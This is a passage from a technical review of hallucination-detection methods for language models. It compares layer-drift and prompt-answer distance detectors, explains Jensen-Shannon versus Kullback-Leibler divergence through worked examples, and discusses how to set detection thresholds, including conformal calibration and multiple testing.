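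Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev (2025), in *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, also treat a small difference as a warning, but they compare the prompt with the answer. They study answers based on supplied documents. The hidden states of the prompt's tokens form one group and those of the answer's tokens another, and the distance between the groups is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

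MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ come from the prompt, y and y′ from the answer, and k measures how similar two vectors are. MMD is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution, and it grows as their distributions become more different.

Oblovatny and colleagues expected hallucinated answers to lie farther from their prompts than grounded ones, but found the opposite in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so their score is the negative of the distance. They suggest that hallucination is a kind of lazy computation in which the model rephrases its input, while a correct answer takes more reasoning and moves the hidden states farther. Ding and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but neither group tested it directly by measuring how much reasoning an answer required.

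In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025) examined attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens. According to Oblovatny and colleagues, that work found that hallucinated answers had weaker connections to their context than grounded ones. A hallucinated answer can therefore be farther from its prompt by one internal measure and closer by another. Two researchers worked on both papers.

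### Whether a fixed rule can hold

The detectors that look for change or distance disagree about what a false answer looks like.

| Method | What it compares | Sign of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| HalluShift | Layers two apart | Learned from labels |
| SIVR | All layers at once | Learned from labels |
| Layer skipping | Successive steps between layers | Sharp reversal |
| D2HScore | Adjacent layers, and tokens within a layer | Small difference |
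| Prompt-answer distance | Prompt tokens and answer tokens | Small distance |

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026), in the third row, subtracts each layer's distribution from the next layer's and checks whether successive changes point in opposite directions. If the probability of "Olympia" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then drops to 0.3, the change has reversed direction. The method treats a sharp reversal as a sign of hallucination.

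This doesn't have to conflict with D2HScore. Both rules would work if a true answer moved a long way in a steady direction while a false one went back and forth. But D2HScore adds up the lengths of the steps and ignores their direction, so it gives a false answer that makes large steps back and forth a high drift score and accepts it, whereas the layer-skipping method flags it.

The clearest evidence against a fixed rule comes from chain-of-embedding, an older method that uses no labels. It treats large steps between layers as a sign of truth and large turns as a sign of error. Srey and colleagues tested one version, CoE-R, on two of Meta's models. On SciQ, its AUROC was 0.654 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the rule for the 8B model would raise its AUROC to 0.677. The changes between layers were therefore about equally informative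 in both models, but a high CoE-R score tended to indicate truth in the 3B model and error in the 8B model.

The direction can also depend on the questions. Ding and colleagues tested the same version on Llama-3.1-8B too, and it had an AUROC of 0.774 on Belebele. They measured 0.676 on MMLU, but Srey and colleagues measured 0.483 on MMLU with the same model. Differences in the prompts or in the choice of questions may explain the gap. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which tracks hidden states over several turns of a conversation, likewise reports that internal signals don't transfer to every task.

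D2HScore provides the strongest evidence for a fixed rule. Its AUROC was at least 0.60 in all 20 combinations of model and test that Ding and colleagues report for it, so its direction was never wrong. Most of those tests involve mathematics or reading comprehension, and none ask for short facts. CoE-R's direction was wrong for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests that do, SciQ and TriviaQA. Most detectors that reword questions have been tried on short factual questions, so this gap in the D2HScore results matters most for comparing the two approaches.

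Labels can show whether a higher value of a feature indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. Srey and colleagues trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the two chain-of-embedding features, step size and angle, using labels for which answers were correct, and the AUROC rose consistently. With only two features, such a classifier can learn little more than the direction and weight of each, so much of the gain probably came from correcting the direction.

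Oblovatny and colleagues tried to do without hallucination labels in a revised paper, *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2026). Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which gather information from other tokens separately, and the method has to choose which heads to read. They chose them using data for natural language inference (NLI). These are the AUROCs on answers to SQuAD questions:

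| Model | Heads chosen on SNLI | Heads chosen on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.94 | 0.43 |

SNLI and MNLI are both standard NLI collections, yet the heads chosen on MNLI scored worse than guessing for every model. A user could not tell which set of heads was the bad one without some labelled hallucinations.

Learning only the direction shouldn't take many labels. With 50 true and 50 false answers, a detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06. A score of 0.32 would be three standard errors below that, so the user could be fairly sure the rule needed reversing. Learning how much weight to give each of many layers takes more data, and the evidence from chain-of-embedding suggests that even the small check needs repeating for each new model and kind of question.

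## Jensen-Shannon divergence compared with Kullback-Leibler divergence

A detector that compares a model's predictions across wordings or layers needs a formula for how far apart two distributions are. Sui and colleagues considered KL divergence and JSD for DSSP-RAG, and argued that only JSD suits the task. The two formulas behave differently mostly when tokens are very improbable.

### Definitions

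Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same tokens, and let P(i) be the probability of token i under P. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂[P(i) / Q(i)], summed over all tokens.

*Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) informally describes Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the information lost when distribution Q is used in place of distribution P. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of its probability. If tokens come from P but an observer expects Q, KL(P‖Q) is the observer's average extra surprise compared with expecting P. It is never negative, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. The unit is the bit, or the nat if natural logarithms are used (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

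JSD compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

JSD also equals H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], where H is the entropy, or average surprise, of a distribution. To interpret this form, suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then draws a token from the chosen distribution. JSD is the average number of bits of information the token gives about the result of the flip. It ranges from 0 bits, when P and Q are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no tokens in common.

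### When only the unlikely tokens differ

Suppose "Austen", "Brontë" and "Eliot" are the only possible first tokens of an answer to "Who wrote *Emma*?" The original question gives P and a rewording gives Q, and both put most of the probability on "Austen". The last three columns show how many bits each token contributes.

| Token | P | Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
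| Brontë | 0.05 | 0.0999 | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| Eliot | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.448 | −0.001 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | 0.398 | 0.099 | 0.031 |

KL(P‖Q) is four times larger than KL(Q‖P), mostly because of "Eliot". KL(P‖Q) weights the logarithm of 0.05/0.0001, about 9 bits, by 0.05, while KL(Q‖P) weights the logarithm of the reverse ratio by 0.0001.

Each further tenfold reduction in the probability of "Eliot" under Q raises KL(P‖Q) by about 0.17 bits. When that probability is exactly zero, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while JSD has risen only from 0.0306 to 0.0311. Mathematically, a softmax never produces an exact zero, but a computer can round a tiny probability to zero. Adding a small constant to every probability avoids the infinity, but KL then depends on the constant. In this example, a constant of 10⁻⁶ gives about 0.73 bits and 10⁻¹⁰ gives about 1.39.

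JSD can't grow like this because the midpoint M(i) is always at least half of P(i), as Nielsen (2019) shows in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*. The ratio P(i)/M(i) is therefore at most 2, and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. KL(P‖M) is an average of these logarithms, so it can't exceed 1 bit. The same limit applies to KL(Q‖M), and therefore to JSD, which is the average of the two. A token with probability p under P and zero under Q adds exactly p/2 bits to JSD, so "Eliot" can add at most 0.025 bits here, however improbable the rewording makes it.

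### When the answer changes

Now suppose another rewording gives R = (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so the model switches from "Austen" to "Brontë". "Eliot" has the same probability under both and contributes nothing to KL, which is

0.90 · log₂ 18 − 0.05 · log₂ 18 = 0.85 × 4.170 = 3.54 bits.

It is the same in both directions, because R is P with two of its values swapped. For JSD, the midpoint is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), and each half of the formula gives

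0.90 · log₂(0.90/0.475) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.475) = 0.830 − 0.162 ≈ 0.67 bits.

The next table compares the two cases. Symmetrized KL, also called the Jeffreys divergence, is the sum of KL in both directions. The ratio is the score for the changed answer divided by the score for the changed tail.

| Measure | Tail changes (P and Q) | Answer changes (P and R) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, from P to the rewording | 0.40 | 3.54 | 8.9 |
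| KL, from the rewording to P | 0.10 | 3.54 | 35.9 |
| Symmetrized KL | 0.50 | 7.09 | 14.3 |
| JSD | 0.03 | 0.67 | 21.8 |

JSD scores the changed answer 22 times as high as the tail difference, compared with 9 times for KL(P‖Q) and 36 times for KL(Q‖P). But a detector that always used KL(Q‖P) would lose that advantage whenever the original wording, rather than the rewording, made a token very improbable. Which case will occur isn't known beforehand, so a symmetric measure is the safer choice.

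Every measure in the table gives the changed answer a higher score than the tail difference, so a suitable threshold on any of them would separate the two cases. KL(P‖Q) would score the tail difference as high as the changed answer only if the rewording gave "Eliot" a probability of about 10⁻²³. But real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, and small contributions from many of them can add up.

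When two answers have similar probabilities, a low KL or JSD doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding gives the same answer under both wordings. If one wording gives (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and another gives (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), the leading answer changes from "Austen" to "Brontë", but KL is only 0.008 bits and JSD 0.002 bits. Both are well below their scores for the tail difference, where the answer stayed the same.

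### The square root of JSD

JSD is not a distance in the mathematical sense because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. For example, JSD is 1 bit between a distribution that is certain of "Austen" and one that is certain of "Brontë", but only 0.311 bits from either to a distribution that gives each name a probability of ½. Going through the even distribution therefore totals 0.623 bits, which is less than the direct 1 bit. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives the same counterexample in nats.

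The square root of JSD satisfies the triangle inequality. In this example, the detour is 0.558 + 0.558 = 1.116, longer than the direct route of 1. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a close relative of JSD that is a true distance. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proved that no power of JSD above ½ is a true distance. Symmetrized KL also violates the triangle inequality. *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* gives an example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the two short steps add up to 0.135, less than the direct step of 0.270.

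The triangle inequality is useful when a detector compares several wordings. If two rewordings each lie within 0.2 of the original, they can't be more than 0.4 apart. Okamura notes that the inequality can also speed up clustering and searches for near neighbors. For a single pair of wordings, taking the square root changes only the threshold, because the scores keep the same order and so the AUROC doesn't change.

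Taking the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) before averaging over layers can change which of two questions scores higher. Suppose one question has JSDs of 0.5 and 0 at two layers, and another has 0.2 at both. The first has the higher average JSD, 0.25 against 0.20, but the second has the higher average square root, 0.45 against 0.35. A paper that averages over layers therefore needs to state whether it used the JSD or its square root.

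### DSSP-RAG's case for JSD

Sui and colleagues also plotted KL early in their work. Unlike JSD, it was high in the middle layers whether or not the model hallucinated, so they concluded that it couldn't distinguish the two cases. They list answers only for the two questions behind the JSD curves, and they don't report an AUROC for KL.

KL could still distinguish hallucinations from known answers even if it is high for both. If it reached 5 bits for known answers and 9 for hallucinations, a threshold of 7 would separate them. KL needs its own threshold because its scale differs from that of Jensen-Shannon divergence. A proper test would score the same answers with both measures, using both directions for KL, and compare the AUROCs.

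One of their mathematical arguments against KL is that it is asymmetric. They write that KL(P‖Q) penalizes Q's deviations from P "but not vice versa", which could amplify noise. Swapping the two wordings does change the score, and there is rarely a good reason to favor one order. But symmetrized KL would also fix this. Nielsen points out that symmetrized KL has no upper limit and that its sensitivity can cause numerical problems.

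Sui and colleagues also argue that JSD's upper limit filters out noise from syntax while keeping differences in meaning. The limit does reduce the effect of very improbable tokens, as the "Eliot" example shows. KL has no such limit, which may well explain why it was high in the middle layers, where the output step can produce badly calibrated probabilities. But improbable tokens are not the same as syntactic differences. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Austen" under one wording and "Jane" under another. If the probabilities are those of P and R, JSD is 0.67 bits, the same as for a switch to "Brontë". Neither formula uses the tokens' meanings, so neither can distinguish a change of style from a change of answer.

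The upper limit also makes large differences harder to tell apart. If two wordings each give 0.99 to a different token and 0.01 to the other's, KL is 6.5 bits and JSD is 0.92. At 0.9999 and 0.0001, KL doubles to 13.3 while JSD rises only to 0.999. This hardly matters for deciding whether an answer changed. It could matter for choosing where to add retrieved documents, since DSSP-RAG looks for the layer with the largest JSD and several layers might be close to the maximum. (The detector's threshold of 1.0 is a separate problem, because it equals JSD's maximum in bits.)

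DSSP-RAG uses KL divergence for another purpose. During training, Sui and colleagues penalize the KL divergence between the model's predictions with outside documents and its predictions from internal knowledge alone, to keep the documents from shifting the output too far. An asymmetric measure makes sense here because the two distributions have different roles.

JSD is a sensible default for comparing two wordings because it is symmetric and less sensitive than KL to tiny probabilities. However, Sui and colleagues haven't shown that it detects more hallucinations than KL does.

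### KL from a fixed reference

KL can work well when one of the distributions is a natural reference point. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, applies it to attention. For each token it writes, an attention head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the earlier tokens, so the weights form a probability distribution A. Van Dijk measures how far A lies from a uniform distribution U, which gives each of the T earlier tokens a weight of 1/T. In this case KL simplifies to

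KL(A‖U) = log T − H(A).

For a head that assigns four tokens weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, log T is 1.386 nats and the entropy is 0.940, so KL is 0.446. KL would be 0 if the four weights were equal and 1.386 if one token had all the weight.

Most objections to KL don't apply when the reference is the uniform distribution U. U never gives a token zero probability, so KL can't be infinite, and its maximum is log T for a text of T tokens. The direction isn't arbitrary, because U is always the reference. However, the maximum rises with the length of the text, from 2.3 nats for 10 tokens to 6.9 for 1,000. Van Dijk tested whether prompt and answer lengths alone predicted correctness on TriviaQA, and found that they performed about as well as chance or had a weak inverse relationship with correctness.

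The detector averages KL over the answer's tokens for each head, and a probe trained on labelled answers combines these averages. The detector needs only one answer and no reworded prompts. Van Dijk tested it on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

| Questions | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.80 |
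| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.95 |

On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. Van Dijk took the two 0.70 figures from an earlier paper by Bazarova and colleagues, so the setups may differ. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary probe on the hidden states did slightly better, with 0.850 against 0.835. The TruthfulQA results come from only 216 examples.

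These results are good evidence that a KL-based feature can help detect false answers, but they don't show whether a high or a low value suggests one. Van Dijk expects near-uniform attention when a model lacks knowledge, but also expects hallucinations to involve attention concentrated on misleading tokens. The probe learns from labels how to weigh each head, so it can work even if a high value suggests a false answer in one head and a true answer in another. Van Dijk didn't try JSD, which might have done just as well, and didn't compare different wordings. The results are therefore evidence against a general rule that KL is unsuitable, but they don't contradict what Sui and colleagues saw in their plots.

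### JSD for more than two wordings

With several rewordings, a detector can average the JSD over all pairs or use a single formula for the whole group. Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, gives the general form for n distributions with weights wⱼ that sum to 1:

JSD(P₁, …, Pₙ) = Σ wⱼ · KL(Pⱼ‖P̄) = H(P̄) − Σ wⱼ · H(Pⱼ),

where P̄ is the weighted average of the distributions. He traces the idea to work by Robin Sibson in 1969, more than 20 years before the paper that researchers usually cite. The highest possible value is the entropy of the weights. With equal weights this is log₂ n, or 1 bit for two wordings, 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten.

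The JSD of n equally weighted distributions can reach log₂ n bits, so a threshold chosen for two wordings won't suit ten. Dividing by log₂ n puts every score between 0 and 1, but scores for different numbers of wordings still aren't equivalent. Suppose nine wordings give the distribution P, which favors "Austen", and one gives R, which favors "Brontë". The JSD of all ten is 0.28 bits, less than half the 0.67 bits for P and R alone, and dividing by log₂ 10 (3.32) lowers it to 0.08. The lower score is helpful if the odd result comes from a faulty rewording, but not if that rewording is the only one to expose a false answer. A detector that used the largest JSD between any two wordings would still report 0.67 bits.

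In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used a version of this method on questions about subjects such as euthanasia. They studied how consistent the models' opinions were, so their results are not evidence about false answers. They chose JSD over KL because it is symmetric and has an upper limit, much as Sui and colleagues did. They used the centroid, the distribution with the smallest average JSD from all the others, instead of the average distribution.

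Moore and colleagues also explain why they didn't count the answers and compute their entropy. Counting ignores how confident the model was. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips, and the count changes just as it would if the probability fell from 1 to 0. JSD is about 0.0003 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

Their reported maximum scores, about 0.46 for questions with two possible answers and 0.56 for those with three, probably come from a different version of JSD than the one in their formula. When the model is certain of a different answer each time, the formula gives 0.31 and 0.46 bits. The square root of JSD in nats gives 0.46 and 0.56, and SciPy, a popular Python library, returns this square root by default. The versions are easy to confuse, and a reader who applied a threshold from one to scores from the other would flag the wrong answers.

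The same paper reports that its program sometimes returned infinity for JSD, which is always finite in theory, when rounding errors gave one outcome all the probability and the others zero. Moore and colleagues fixed this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every value and rescaling. A constant this small barely changes JSD but can determine the value of KL.

### When the values aren't probabilities

KL divergence and JSD both compare probability distributions, so they can't be applied directly to hidden states, which are vectors. A researcher can either use the model's output layer to convert each layer's hidden state into a probability distribution over tokens, or compare the hidden states with a measure designed for vectors.

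Bu, Zou and colleagues first tried KL divergence in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026). Using a single prompt, they measured the divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. It generally fell with depth, but the curves for individual tokens were very irregular and followed no consistent pattern. They attribute this to the mismatch between the middle layers and the output step. The tuned lens might have helped, but they wanted to avoid the extra computation. They don't report how well KL detected wrong answers or whether JSD gave smoother curves, so their experience is a reason for caution with KL but doesn't show that it fails to detect them.

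They switched to cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The detector tracks s(ℓ), the similarity between a token's hidden state at layer ℓ and its final hidden state. It finds the layer τ where s(ℓ) bends most sharply, then combines two scores. The first is higher when s(ℓ) varies little before τ, and the second is the average slope after τ. On Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector's AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.751 for semantic entropy. The method doesn't need to generate extra answers, and with Qwen-7B it cut the running time on two question sets from about 25 hours to one.

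The explanation for this success is less convincing. Bu and colleagues observed that confident answers settle early. But the final state has a similarity of 1 with itself, so with L layers the average slope after the bend is simply

(1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ).

In a 32-layer model, a token that reaches 0.9 by a bend at layer 12 scores 0.1/20 = 0.005. A token still at 0.4 at layer 28 scores 0.6/4 = 0.15, so the second token counts as 30 times more confident. The two detection scores are also weak separately, with AUROCs of 0.410 and 0.498 on SQuAD with Qwen-7B, yet their combination reached 0.719. This could happen if their errors cancel out, but the paper doesn't show that they do.

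A more general weakness of cosine similarity is that it weights every direction equally, while the output step does not. For example, a hidden state with just two numbers might be (10, 1) under one wording and (10, −1) under another. The cosine similarity between these states is 0.98. If the score for "Austen" is twice the second number and the score for "Brontë" is the negative of that, the probability of "Austen" falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The JSD between the two output distributions is 0.87 bits, but a detector based on cosine similarity would miss this nearly complete change of answer.

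Wasserstein distance, which HalluShift uses between layers, depends on how far probability moves, so it can reflect meaning if the researcher supplies a sensible distance between tokens. Going from P to R moves 0.85 of the probability. Moving that much between "Austen" and "Jane" gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.085 if the two tokens are 0.1 apart, while moving it between "Austen" and "Brontë" gives 0.85 if they are 1 apart. KL and JSD would each give both changes the same score.

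Wasserstein distance depends on a distance between each pair of tokens, which is difficult to choose. Token numbers are arbitrary, so the differences between them are meaningless. Distances between the model's token vectors are a more natural choice, but rival answers often have similar vectors because they belong to the same category, such as novelists or capital cities. Wasserstein distance can also compare two prompts by treating each prompt's hidden states as a set of equally weighted points. This works even when the prompts have different numbers of tokens, so it would remove the need for rewordings of equal length. With only one hidden state per wording, however, it reduces to the ordinary distance between two vectors.

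## Choosing the threshold that turns a score into a warning

Someone has to choose the threshold score above which the detector warns users that an answer may be false. A lower threshold catches more false answers but also flags more true ones.

### How many warnings are right

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false answers but also 20% of the true ones. It raises 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms, so only 31% of its warnings are right. The unflagged answers are still more reliable than the full set, because only 20 of those 740 are false, or 2.7% instead of 10%.

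The share of correct warnings depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are false. If b is the base rate, c the share of false answers caught and f the share of true answers flagged, then

share of warnings that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

Base rates ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%, across the 80 combinations of model and question set that Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. The table shows the same detector at those three rates, at the original 10%, and at 1%.

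| False answers per 1,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 40 | 32 | 192 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 270 | 216 | 146 | 60% |
| 780 | 624 | 44 | 93% |

If 1% of answers are hallucinations, the detector can flag no more than 0.8% of true answers if at least half its warnings are to be right. A threshold that works for a weak model may therefore annoy users of a stronger one with false warnings.

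AUROC doesn't settle the choice, because it summarizes performance over all thresholds and a user needs only one. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports both AUROC and the share of false answers caught when 10% of true ones are flagged. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.928 and caught 81% of false answers at that false alarm rate, while a measure of word overlap between samples had an AUROC of 0.867 and caught only 30%. The method with the higher AUROC can even catch fewer false answers. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, the paper's proposed method had a higher AUROC than word overlap with DeepSeek-v2-Lite (0.913 against 0.904) but caught less at 10% false alarms (68% against 73%).

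### The thresholds in DSSP-RAG and SAC3

DSSP-RAG's threshold of 1.0 equals the maximum that Sui and colleagues give for JSD, so a single comparison of two distributions could never exceed it. But the system evidently does retrieve documents. With Llama-2-7B, it answers 55.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 30.5% for the same model without retrieval.

A sum over token positions would explain the figure, since with 15 tokens in each wording, an average JSD of 0.07 bits would add up to 1.05 bits. It would also explain why the prompt specifies rewordings of equal length, but the paper never mentions such a sum. A sum over layers fits less well, because the published curve crosses the threshold at individual layers.

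If DSSP-RAG does add up scores across token positions, the effect of its 1.0 threshold depends on the length of the question. An average of 0.05 bits per token gives 0.5 for a 10-token question and 1.5 for a 30-token one, so the detector would flag only the longer question. Sui and colleagues describe a grid search for two of their training weights but not for the threshold. Anyone rebuilding the detector would do better to choose a new threshold than to copy theirs.

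Zhang and colleagues test SAC3 with a threshold of 0.5 on prime-number and senator questions, using only false answers. Rewording flags 93.2% of the false answers about primes and 97.0% of those about senators, while resampling flags 48.2% and 29.6%. This test is in one respect easier than a balanced one, because a detector that flagged everything would score 100%, although Zhang and colleagues call it more challenging. The results show that rewording gives false answers higher scores than resampling does, but they don't show how many true answers would also score above 0.5.

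The results for the combined score, which adds a verifier model's disagreements to SAC3's own, are also puzzling. With Guanaco-33B as the verifier, the share of false senator answers flagged falls from 97.0% to 85.6%. The published formula can't produce this drop if the threshold stays at 0.5, because the verifier's terms are never negative and so can't lower a score. Zhang and colleagues presumably rescaled the sum, and a reader who applied 0.5 to the formula as printed would get different warnings.

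A test set with only a few true answers can be almost as misleading. In *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025), a detector that compares answers with source documents correctly classifies 91.6% of a set of GPT-3 biographies, but it flags half of the accurate ones. Since 92% of the set is hallucinated, flagging every biography would have been slightly more accurate.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled answers

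The simplest way to choose a threshold is to use answers that people or a judge model have already labelled true or false. The researcher scores these answers, picks the threshold that meets a target, such as catching 80% of the false ones, and applies it to new answers. With 100 false answers in this calibration set, the catch rate on new answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so it could easily be 75% or 85%.

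Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested such thresholds for 19 detectors. They used 500 labelled answers to choose a threshold for every target catch rate from 0 to 100%, then measured the actual catch rates on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual rates, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B. Self-Detection is a detector that rewords the question.

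| Detector | Calibrated on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Self-Detection | 8.2 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| INSIDE (compares hidden states of several answers) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |
| Model's stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Self-Detection and stated confidence miss their targets by the most, even when the calibration questions come from TriviaQA itself. A likely reason is that both produce few distinct scores. If 30% of false answers share one score, any threshold must flag all of them or none.

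For most detectors, calibrating the threshold on school mathematics (GSM8K) and then using it on trivia made the gap larger. One exception was semantic entropy with GPT-4o-mini, which missed by 6.0 points when calibrated on TriviaQA and by 4.5 when calibrated on GSM8K. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini got too few trivia questions wrong for calibration to produce a reliable threshold.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

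Conformal calibration uses labelled answers to set a threshold with a guarantee. Sinha uses it to limit the share of false answers missed, α. For α = 0.05, the steps are as follows.

1. Collect n false answers and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position (n + 1)α as the threshold.
3. Flag any new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 false answers, the position is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If a new false answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The detector misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds for any score, however poor. (When the position isn't a whole number, it has to be rounded down. Sinha rounds up, which can push the miss rate very slightly above α.)

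The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a user with an unlucky set will miss more. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which keeps the error below a chosen level with high probability. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of false answers, a user with 99 examples would have to set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

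The guarantee covers missed errors but not false alarms. On Natural Questions, where Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the detector caught 95.8% of them and flagged no true answers. On HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote to sound plausible, it caught 94.5% but also flagged every true answer. The average scores barely differed, at 0.332 for false answers and 0.302 for true ones, so any threshold low enough to catch nearly all the false answers also flagged the true ones. Even with the target detection rate lowered to 80%, the detector flagged 90% of true answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of the false answers and flagged 7% of the true ones.

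### Combining several scores by multiple testing

The same idea can limit false alarms if the calibration set consists of true answers. For a new answer, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + n).

If three of 99 true answers score at least as high as the answer being tested, p is 4/100 = 0.04. Flagging every answer with p ≤ 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, on average.

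A user with several detectors might want to flag an answer whenever any of them does, but the false alarms would accumulate. Four independent scores with a 10% false-alarm rate each would together flag 34% of true answers. Li and colleagues control this with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once. They compute a p-value for each of K scores, sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and flag the prompt if the j-th smallest is at or below

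α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] · j/K for any j,

where ε is a small safety margin. With four scores, α = 0.1 and ε close to 0, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.50 would lead to a warning, because the second-smallest is below 0.024, although the smallest alone is above its limit of 0.012. Two fairly unusual scores can therefore count together.

If the calibration set is large enough, the method keeps the false-alarm rate below α with high probability. The experiments don't test this guarantee. Li and colleagues tuned the formula's multiplier empirically to reach 10% false alarms, and they acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong guarantee. The experiments do show that the combination is dependable. It caught 82% to 91% of hallucination-prone prompts on TriviaQA and 57% to 71% on CoQA, always close to the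 best single score, which changed from model to model.

These catch rates probably overstate how well the detectors work, because of how Li and colleagues label the prompts. They sample 20 answers to each prompt and count the prompt as safe only if at least 18 resemble the reference answer. A prompt with 17 good answers and three that differ from the reference therefore counts as prone to hallucination. A warning triggered by that variation counts as a correct catch, even though someone who received one of the 17 good answers would call it a false alarm.

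### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The methods above need either several answers or a separate detector. Villani and colleagues propose the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which uses the token probabilities from a single answer. They first compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at every token of many true answers. Pooling these values gives a curve F₀(z), the share of tokens with an entropy of z or less. For a new answer with average entropy h̄ and highest entropy h_max, the score is

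CES = √[F₀(h̄) · F₀(h_max)].

If the average lies at the 70th percentile of the pooled tokens and the maximum at the 95th, CES is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82. The user still has to choose a threshold. Villani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, both missed errors and false alarms become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the entropies of an answer's tokens are independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge isn't strictly true. They also warn that the score is weak for answers of fewer than 10 tokens, and many factual answers are shorter than that.

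The CES paper says that its scores are comparable across models and tasks without choosing a new threshold. The main results are AUROCs, which can't test this claim, and there is reason to doubt it because a longer answer has more chances to contain a high-entropy token. If tokens were independent, the maximum token entropy would exceed the 95th percentile in 23% of true answers with five tokens and 92% of those with 50. The second factor in the formula therefore rises with length even when the answer is true.

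On Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of CES ranged from 0.57 on Natural Questions to 0.79 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the tokens are on average, scored 0.57 and 0.78. Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build the curve and evaluate the score, so these figures may be slightly optimistic. An unsupervised version, which builds the curve from unlabelled answers, performs about as well, but its guarantee assumes few of those answers are false.

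### When conditions change after calibration

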